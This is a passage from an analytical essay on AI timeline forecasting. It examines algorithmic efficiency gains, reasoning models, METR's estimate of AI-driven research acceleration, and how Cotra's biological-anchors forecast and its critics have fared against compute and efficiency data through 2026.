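A more direct test is to run new software on old machines and old software on new ones. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider did this with programs that solve logic puzzles, as Ho and colleagues describe. They ran solvers from 2019 on hardware from about 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on hardware from 2019. Both combinations solved a similar number of puzzles, so two decades of better software had helped about as much as two decades of better hardware.

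Some of these records show very regular improvement. On a standard set of planning problems, commercial software became twice as fast every 13 months for 21 years, with the hardware held fixed. The head of a company that sold such software designed that test. In a different comparison, covering the same general class of problems, better methods made solvers 50 times as fast between about 2001 and 2020, which is a doubling only about every three and a half years. In one recent set, 62% of the problems took more than 24 hours with the old software and hardware, but an average of 104 seconds with the new. An average speedup doesn't show that some problems went from impractical to easy.

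Many algorithms also have not improved steadily. Sherry and Thompson examined more than 100 families of algorithms. For problems with a million items, 30% to 43% of the families had improved faster than hardware, while many others had hardly improved.

A steady record in one field can't be used to predict when another will reach the same level. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, but Go programs didn't reach AlphaGo's level until almost two decades later. The two games are similar in many ways, and programmers already had a long record of progress in chess. They could not have used it to predict the date for Go, because that depended on a discovery that chess programs hadn't needed.

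### Reasoning models

The largest recent change of method in language models is the move to reasoning models, which became prominent with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. After the usual training on text, developers train these models with reinforcement learning on problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming. This teaches them to write out a long series of steps, check them and try other approaches before answering.

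Reasoning models move some of the computation from training to use. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, 10,000 tokens of reasoning add about 7 × 10^14 operations to an answer. Ho and Berg, cited by Epoch AI, estimate that the early reasoning models did about as well on difficult science and mathematics tests as ordinary models trained with ten times as much compute.

Suppose reasoning lets a developer spend 10^25 FLOP on training instead of 10^26. The 9 × 10^25 FLOP saved would cover the extra reasoning in about 120 billion answers. The developer would use far less compute overall if the model only had to solve a few thousand research problems, but answering billions of routine questions a day would use up the saving within months. The mix of training and runtime compute that minimizes the total therefore depends on what people want the system to do, so a single figure for training compute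 no longer describes what an ability requires.

Reasoning models have a new training goal, a new kind of training data and a new use for runtime compute. This can be seen as the sort of change Yudkowsky predicted, to a method that "eats computing power in a different way than you imagine it being consumed". Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on three of the four measures it examined. On those three, reasoning models brought a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

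Scott Alexander, in his review on Astral Codex Ten, sees reasoning models as a continuation of earlier progress. He accepts that the trend in the length of tasks models can do changed around 2024, but doesn't think the change was large enough to be the break Yudkowsky expected. Reasoning models are still transformers, developers still begin by training them to predict text, and the improvement can be expressed as a multiple of compute. If progress is already about tenfold a year, a tenfold gain equals one year of progress. The ideas weren't entirely new either, since AlphaGo had already combined reinforcement learning with a long search before each move in 2016.

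Reasoning models are a new method by the definition used here. But a forecaster in 2020 who did not consider them and had a good estimate of overall progress would not have been far wrong. The change was moderate because reasoning models built on existing large language models. Epoch AI suggests that training for reasoning would have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2 and became valuable only at the scale of GPT-4 or later. The value of this training, too, seems to depend on how much compute developers have.

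It is less clear whether the faster pace will last. Reinforcement learning at first used only a small part of developers' compute, so they could increase it very quickly. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicted early in 2026 that progress would slow again, in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute. If that is right, the recent trend is a temporary effect of adopting the method, and extrapolating it would overestimate later progress.

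### When AI speeds up the research

All the past rates also reflect how much research people were doing. Developers have had to keep adding researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that the number of people working in AI laboratories has grown by roughly 140% a year since ChatGPT's release. AI systems now do part of the research as well.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed study of the effect. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data on training, compute and unreleased models, and METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. On an index that combines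 many tests, they have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute. It attributes most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate of that share, which is very uncertain, as about 80%. The AI systems mainly assisted human researchers instead of working independently. In informal polls, staff thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR considers this very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals don't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

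Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period.

If the estimate is right, the effect on compute requirements could be larger than a doubling suggests. Alexander cites Epoch AI's industry figures, in which training compute grows 3.6 times a year and efficiency 3 times, so "effective compute" grows about 10.7 times. For total progress to go twice as fast, effective compute would have to grow by 10.7 × 10.7, or about 114 times a year. If actual compute kept growing at the same rate, methods would have to supply a factor of about 32 a year instead of 3. This number is only an illustration, because the calculation assumes that scores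 on the index rise linearly with the logarithm of effective compute and applies industry figures to one company. But a forecaster who kept using the old factor of 3 would soon greatly overestimate the compute needed.

Even informed people have found the pace of AI progress hard to predict. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

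The rate at which requirements fall could keep rising, because better AI can speed up the research that produces better AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. She now works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

How far this can go depends partly on where past progress came from. If the most valuable discoveries help only at large scale, AI researchers will need ever larger training runs to find and use them, and the supply of chips will limit the pace. For this reason, Epoch AI's newsletter leans against the view that automated research would make progress accelerate dramatically. If most progress came from better data, computation may limit progress less. Patel and Han report Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could find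 better data by training models on different selections of text and comparing the results. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

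## What this means for forecasts based on biology

Cotra's anchors give six estimates of the compute needed for training, and the highest is ten trillion times the lowest. To get a date from them, she had to decide how likely each estimate was to be right and when a developer could afford that much compute.

### From six anchors to one date

Cotra set the weights from the top down, starting with the evolution anchor. She gave about a 90% chance that this much computation or less would be enough with the methods of 2020. She could see how someone might defend 75%, but not 50% or less. She then gave an 80% chance that the long-horizon estimate or less computation would be enough. She regards that estimate as a naive default because it assumes a network somewhat larger than the brain, the usual kind of training, and no shortcuts for skills that take months or years to learn.

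She divided the 80% according to how plausible she found various shortcuts. She gave the medium class the largest share because she thought that tricks such as splitting long tasks into short ones could well shorten a horizon of months by a factor of 100 to 1,000, but that shortening it to seconds or minutes would be harder. Several researchers had told her that learning to predict what happens next might account for most of the computation used in training, which favored the short class.

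She also assumed that better methods would reduce each requirement over time, up to a limit:

| Anchor | Weight | Median requirement in 2020 (FLOP) | Time to halve it | Largest total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10^28 | 3.5 years | 100× |
| Short horizon | 20% | 10^31 | 3 years | 100× |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10^33 | 3 years | 1,000× |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10^34 | 2 years | 1,000× |
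| Long horizon | 15% | 10^38 | 2 years | 10,000× |
| Evolution | 10% | 10^41 | 2 years | 100,000× |
| More than any anchor | 10% | – | – | – |

For the last row she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century, so her forecast for 2100 could never exceed 90%.

Before combining the anchors, she reduced the probability of amounts of computation that companies could already afford. She reduced it less for larger amounts, and by half at 10^25 FLOP. Apart from the lifetime anchor, only the short class lost much probability, about 10%. The reduction applies only to the methods of 2020, and she allowed that the amounts she had ruled out might be enough with later methods.

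We can estimate the median of the combined distribution by adding up the anchors' weights, starting with the anchor that requires the least computation. The lifetime, short and genome anchors come to 35%, and half of the medium class's weight brings the total to 50%. The overall median is therefore close to the medium class's median of 3 × 10^34 FLOP. In Cotra's central forecast, the growing supply of computation had an even chance of reaching the falling requirement by about 2050. The chance was 18% by 2036 and 80% by 2100. Her aggressive settings moved the median to 2040, and her conservative ones moved it to 2090.

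### A bound on the date

Karnofsky agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard of this forecast but still relies on it. He expects companies to sell narrow systems, learn from how people use them and gradually broaden them, improving the methods as they go. He doesn't expect anyone to build transformative AI by brute force, with one enormous training run on the hardest tasks.

Karnofsky defends Cotra's calculation as a limit on how late AGI can arrive. Once a developer can afford the brute-force route, he argues, someone will either take it or already have found a cheaper one. He contrasts the calculation with climate models, which try to include every major influence on temperature and produce a best guess. Cotra's calculation leaves out influences that he considers almost certain to matter, so he doesn't use it to pick the most likely year.

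He does use it, along with informal judgement, to set probabilities:

- At least 10% by 2036. He has little sympathy for anyone who says less than that or more than 50%.
- About 50% by 2060, when by Cotra's projections developers would be "swimming in compute". He would be mildly surprised if transformative AI hadn't arrived by then. On most topics he would translate that into 60–65%, but he thinks such a dramatic claim carries a burden of proof.
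- About two in three by 2100, when developers could afford even the evolution anchor.

The argument needs at least three premises: the brute-force route would work, developers could find enough data and suitable training environments, and affordable computation keeps growing. If any of these might fail, the lower bound on the probability of transformative AI falls in proportion. Suppose Cotra's 80% is the right probability that enough computation will be affordable by 2100, and a forecaster gives an 80% chance that the data and everything else needed will be available too. The chance of transformative AI by 2100 is then at least 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. This is close to Karnofsky's two in three, although he reached his number by judgement.

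A bound of this kind does not show how early AGI might come. Karnofsky accepted this in his reply to Yudkowsky, where he wrote that if someone expects AGI soon for reasons unrelated to biology, the anchors give them no positive argument for changing their mind.

Cotra made a stronger claim for her result. After weighing possible errors in both directions, she treated the dates as a rough central estimate. She agreed that somebody might find a completely different path, which would make her long-run probabilities too low. But she thought her short-run probabilities were probably too high, because developers might also need time to assemble data, test their systems or satisfy regulators. The difference between the two claims matters because a median of 2050 can be a good upper bound even if it is far too late as a central estimate.

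### Would brute force work?

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky disputed the first premise, arguing that the network in Cotra's calculation probably could not reach human intelligence at all. He mostly suspected that the exact GPT design, scaled up to the size she calculated and trained with 2021 techniques, would stop improving "not very far beyond the GPT-3 level". He guessed that it might perform about as well as GPT-4, which did not exist yet, but not much better.

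Nobody has tested Yudkowsky's guess literally, which would take an exact copy of the old design with 3 × 10^14 parameters. Developers have instead adopted mixture-of-experts layers, better data and reinforcement learning. But the guess has held up badly as a judgement of how far large transformers could go. Models with perhaps a hundredth as many parameters now do far more than GPT-4 could, and they still get most of their ability from the kind of training he expected to reach its limits.

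Karnofsky replied in 2021 that he didn't expect the exact GPT design to work either, but that something fairly close to it was a strong contender. Yudkowsky had called the premise tentative and probably false, and Karnofsky said a slightly modified version was also tentative but probably true. The evidence since then favors Karnofsky, but it doesn't establish the premise, because no existing model is transformative in Cotra's sense.

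A reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that if the methods of 2020 level off before reaching AGI, no amount of computation is enough, and the quantity Cotra put a distribution on doesn't exist. Another reader thought 10^35 FLOP would probably be enough because one could try so many things with it.

A third reader suggested an explanation for the trend that would hold even if old methods level off. On this view, each method uses computation well over a certain range, and researchers tend to find methods with a longer range by the time they have the computation to use them. Performance could then keep rising smoothly with computation, although no single method would support the whole rise. The first reader asked why the relation between computation and performance should stay the same from one method to the next, and nobody in the discussion had a good theoretical answer. In practice the relation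 has been fairly smooth since 2020, but developers have used transformers for that whole period.

### Data and more computation

The brute-force route needs more than computation. Karnofsky notes that a developer would also have to let the model attempt the key task an enormous number of times, which might be prohibitively difficult. Cotra's medium-horizon estimate implies about 10^14 examples of nearly nine hours each, or some 10^11 years of experience. The world's population would take about 12 years to accumulate that much. The long-horizon estimate implies about 3 × 10^14 examples of a year each, which would take the world's population almost 40,000 years.

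No developer could collect this data from human activity, so the model would have to practice mostly in simulations, and nobody knows how to simulate the hardest kinds of work. The premise about data therefore looks weak for the training runs that the bound depends on. Developers have avoided the problem by training mostly on single tokens and adding a limited amount of practice on long tasks. Karnofsky's argument allows for this sort of route, which needs less computation, and its existence supports his argument more than any evidence that brute force would work.

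The remaining premise is that affordable computation keeps growing. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's whole forecast amounts to assuming that Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, will continue. If it does, developers will eventually have enough computation for almost any requirement, even repeating evolution. Scott Alexander replied in his review on Astral Codex Ten that this is one background assumption among many, and that the forecast is still useful because it estimates when the computation will be available.

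The objection has more force for the anchors that require more computation. Training runs have recently grown because chips became cheaper and spending rose sharply, and at the present rate the next few generations would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Power supplies may limit a single run to about 10^29 FLOP, and a shortage of data may limit it to about 10^30. To fit the medium-horizon requirement within 10^29 FLOP, better methods would have to reduce it 300,000-fold, but Cotra allowed for a reduction of at most 1,000-fold. If that power limit and her assumptions about methods are both right, no training run could ever meet the median requirement.

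### Uninformative or too high?

Yudkowsky makes two criticisms of Cotra's estimate that are hard to reconcile. He says that it gives no information about when AGI will arrive, and also that its date is too late. But a date we know is too late gives us an upper bound on when AGI will arrive. And if the estimate gave no information, we would have no reason to expect its date to be too late rather than too early.

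He has conceded part of this. In a December 2025 discussion, he saw "a certain justice" in asking a critic whether the estimate is too early or too late. He summarized his reply to Cotra as being that neither of them knew the date and her premises were clearly false, but if she insisted on a direction, her date was too late.

This is consistent if the direction comes from somewhere other than the anchors. Yudkowsky expected researchers to keep looking for new approaches. According to Alexander, Yudkowsky reasoned that AGI would come before 2050 because either deep learning would succeed sooner than Cotra thought, or it wouldn't and somebody would find something better in the meantime. Alexander thinks the first has happened. This reasoning is close to Karnofsky's "that route or a cheaper one", except that Yudkowsky doesn't rely on the brute-force route working.

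### Always thirty years away

Yudkowsky also found the date suspicious. The writer Charles Platt had observed that forecasts always put strong AI about thirty years in the future, which people half-jokingly call Platt's law. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge mentioned it in a 1993 speech, in which he also predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Cotra's 2020 forecast had a median of 2050, also thirty years away. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that her calculation had enough adjustable inputs to produce whatever date already felt reasonable.

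Karnofsky thought the match was less exact than it looked. He believed a trend line through the past forecasts that others had collected would not come close to Platt's line. His own median was forty years away, and he knew several people who had studied the same report and arrived at fifteen years or less. He also argued that "a few decades" had been a good forecast for the last few decades, so a new forecast's resemblance to older ones did not count much against it.

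*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) lists several forecasts anchored on the brain. In 1988, Moravec predicted AGI for 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted the late 2020s. Moravec's forecasts thus put AGI 22 and 41 years away, Kurzweil's and Legg's somewhat under 30, and Cotra's 30. The average is close to 30 years, although the forecasts vary a good deal.

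These forecasts assumed very different computing requirements. Moravec's 1988 forecast required a computer that could perform 10^13 operations per second, whereas Cotra's required a training run of about 3 × 10^34 operations. Some of the agreement between their dates follows from exponential growth in computing, which turns huge differences in the requirement into modest differences in the date. But the dates would also agree if the forecasters had chosen ones that sounded reasonable and adjusted their inputs to fit.

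*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* credits this family of forecasts with a surprisingly good record, especially compared with what most people expected at the time. That seems fair, but Platt's law, the observation that forecasters tend to put AGI thirty years away, could also explain the record. Someone who always says thirty years will be right exactly once, thirty years before AGI arrives. If it arrives around 2030, forecasts from 2000 will look excellent even if comparing computers with the brain did nothing to make them accurate.

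Yudkowsky's suspicion about adjustable inputs also has some support. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, recalls changing each input in Cotra's spreadsheet to what he thought more accurate and getting a median of about 2030. *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* made similar changes and found 2025 to 2040 the most likely period. Yudkowsky asked why, if the same method can give 2030 or 2050, its users don't admit that the intuition comes first. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions.

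Both dates came from the same anchors, so at most one of them could be accurate because of the method. They differ mainly in their inputs for growth, which people could check within a few years.

### How the forecast has fared

Tom Davidson, another researcher at Open Philanthropy, published an extended version of Cotra's model in 2023. He added the effect of AI speeding up its own development. According to Alexander, this moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's inputs with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025, and Alexander applied Crox's findings to Cotra's model as well.

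Neither forecaster accounted for developers training for longer, which raises the computation in a run. Their larger error was in the effect of better methods. They expected it to be about 30% a year, while Epoch AI put it at 200%. That brought the growth in effective compute to 10.7-fold a year. Crox reran Davidson's model with the newer numbers and got AGI in 2030.

Alexander's article gives 3.6-fold a year both as the growth that Cotra and Davidson expected and as the actual growth in physical computation. The figure for actual growth matches Epoch AI's data. The figure for expected growth is harder to confirm, since the original settings of Davidson's model gave only about 2.5-fold a year.

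We can test the candidates with a simplified version of the forecast. Let *R* be the requirement, *C* the size of the largest training run in 2020 and *g* the yearly growth in effective compute. Then:

years until AGI = log(R/C) / log(g)

If *R* is 3 × 10^34 and *C* is GPT-3's 10^23, growth of 2.5-fold a year gives 2049, 3.6-fold gives 2041 and 10.7-fold gives 2031. The slowest rate fits Cotra's median much better, although growth that began at 3.6-fold and slowed later would also fit. Either way, Alexander is right that the growth rate can explain an error of about twenty years.

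The limits Cotra set on improvement from better methods were also too low, or soon will be. Threefold improvement every year from 2020 to 2026 comes to about 730-fold. That is most of the 1,000-fold reduction she allowed the medium class by 2100, and far more than the 100-fold she allowed the short class. If improvement stopped at 1,000-fold, the simplified forecast would give 2035 instead of 2031.

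Cotra said that she had spent less time on the progress of methods than on any other main input, and she let readers change it. But she entered it as a fixed value for each anchor. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems, had pointed out that this made the model overconfident. The model gave less than a 10% chance of AGI as early as many people now expect. Alexander concludes that using a wide distribution for the growth rate would have given early dates much more weight and shown how strongly the result depended on that number.

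Growth hasn't been steady, either. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's index of model capabilities rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, and that the acceleration began in about April 2024. A forecaster who replaces Cotra's constant with a newer one may repeat her mistake.

### Who was less wrong?

In December 2025 Yudkowsky wrote that his criticism of the anchors "stands out as clearly correct in retrospect". He blamed Open Philanthropy, which had sponsored and cited the forecast, more than Cotra.

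Several people disagreed. One commenter doubted that Cotra's dates had aged worse than Yudkowsky's own. In 2017 Yudkowsky made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by January 1, 2030. In December 2022 he wrote that a child conceived then "may have a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. The commenter argued that a generous reading of this remark puts Yudkowsky's median around 2028, and that it was not obvious the truth would be closer to that than to Cotra's date. Yudkowsky replied that saying "I don't know" is better than saying a lot of wrong things.

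Yudkowsky's critics have a point, because a bet at even odds is a kind of forecast. But the bet is hard to use as evidence either way, because it was about human extinction and neither date has arrived. As of late 2026, most forecasts for AGI fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s, according to Alexander, so the direction of Yudkowsky's criticism looks right. The reason he emphasized most, that AGI would need a different approach, has found little support so far.

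Another commenter compared Cotra with a group of superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions, instead of with Yudkowsky. In 2020 Cotra projected training runs costing $1 billion by 2025. In 2022 the superforecasters expected the most expensive run to cost $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, cost an estimated $400 million to train. That is 40% of Cotra's projection and already more than the superforecasters expected for 2050.

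This is evidence that a detailed model can beat good general judgement. However, it concerns spending, which Cotra projected from economic trends without using the brain estimates.

### Do the results support the anchors?

Alexander gives the anchors some of the credit. He writes that they match how far AI has come since 2020 and how far it still seems to have to go. He says the method may have worked as intended, or Cotra may have been lucky.

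The corrected forecast's agreement with current expectations doesn't show that the brain estimate is right. At 10.7-fold annual growth, a 1,000-fold error in the requirement moves the date by only three years. A requirement of 3 × 10^31 FLOP gives 2028 and one of 3 × 10^37 gives 2034, and most people would say that either date fits current expectations. The agreement is therefore consistent with requirements that differ by a factor of at least a million, and it doesn't favor the brain estimate over the others.

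Nobody has measured how much computation a transformative model requires, because nobody has trained one. The corrected date of 2030 agrees only with current expectations, which come largely from watching the same growth in computation and ability. If AGI arrives in 2030, we will know how much computation one method used. That will test whether Cotra's distribution was reasonable, but a result near the middle of the distribution would be weak evidence for the reasoning behind any particular anchor.

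The record does support the growth model, in which the effects of hardware, spending and better methods multiply and the product rises fairly smoothly. Several researchers have now graphed the growth of knowledge in this way, which Yudkowsky doubted anyone could do, though they disagree about the slope.

### Present training runs beside the anchors

We can compare each anchor with the computation used in the largest training runs so far. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took somewhat more than 10^25 FLOP to train. If the largest runs have since grown 3.6-fold a year, they reached about 10^27 FLOP by late 2026. This is an extrapolation, and the true figure could easily be a few times higher or lower.

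Cotra stated her requirements in terms of 2020 methods, so we should also account for six years of improvement in methods. The table shows the remaining shortfall assuming no improvement, threefold improvement a year, and tenfold improvement a year. An Epoch AI researcher gave the tenfold rate as a best guess for all stages of training together.

| Anchor | Computation alone | Methods improve 3× a year | Methods improve 10× a year |
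|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10× short | passed 70-fold | passed 100,000-fold |
| Short horizon | 10,000× short | 14× short | passed 100-fold |
| Genome | 3 million× short | 4,000× short | 3× short |
| Medium horizon | 30 million× short | 40,000× short | 30× short |
| Long horizon | 10^11× short | 10^8× short | 100,000× short |
| Evolution | 10^14× short | 10^11× short | 10^8× short |

Whether the credit is threefold or tenfold a year, developers have passed the median of the lifetime anchor. They have very capable models but no transformative AI, which is consistent with the low weight Cotra gave that anchor. At threefold a year, developers are just reaching the short-horizon class, and at tenfold they are well beyond it and close to the medium-horizon class. Their models can do many tasks lasting hours but fall short of AGI, which seems compatible with both estimates.

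The uncertainty could be larger still. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits a line to the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given level of ability with less training compute than any earlier model. The line implies that the computation needed fell 16- to 60-fold a year. If that pace had continued through 2026, today's largest training runs would be equivalent to roughly 10^33 to 10^35 FLOP with 2020 methods. At the upper end, they would already have passed Cotra's overall median without producing AGI.

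A forecaster who believed the highest rate would therefore have to raise the estimated requirement, unless that rate, which comes from existing abilities, doesn't apply to AGI. The absence of AGI rules out some combinations of a low requirement and fast improvement, but it can't determine either number by itself.

### Estimating the requirement from existing models

Some forecasters now use Cotra's growth model without basing the compute requirement on the brain. An early 2025 rerun of Davidson's model started from a guess that the best systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. It estimated their effective compute at about 10^27 FLOP, measured in terms of 2022 methods. Davidson had estimated that going from 1% to 100% automation takes a millionfold increase in effective compute. Together, these estimates imply that full automation requires about 2 × 10^32 FLOP,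 compared with Davidson's original figure of 10^36, which was taken from anchors like Cotra's.

The new figure starts from systems that people can test, but the 2.5% and the millionfold gap are still guesses. With other plausible values, the rerun gave results up to 10^35 FLOP.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* takes a similar step with better data. It treats the trend in the length of coding tasks that models can do as now better evidence about the requirement than any comparison with the brain. It extrapolates this trend from METR's measurements to the point where AI could replace a company's whole coding staff, then allows for slower growth in computation and for AI's help with research.

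The forecast still depends on the forecaster's judgement. A December 2025 revision of the model moved its date for fully automated coding back by three to five years, mostly because of a change in how it represented AI's contribution to research, and less because of new measurements. One of the forecasters also names two abilities that may prove harder than the trend suggests: learning continually on the job and learning from little data. People do both well, but a trend in coding tasks may not show how far current methods are from doing the same.
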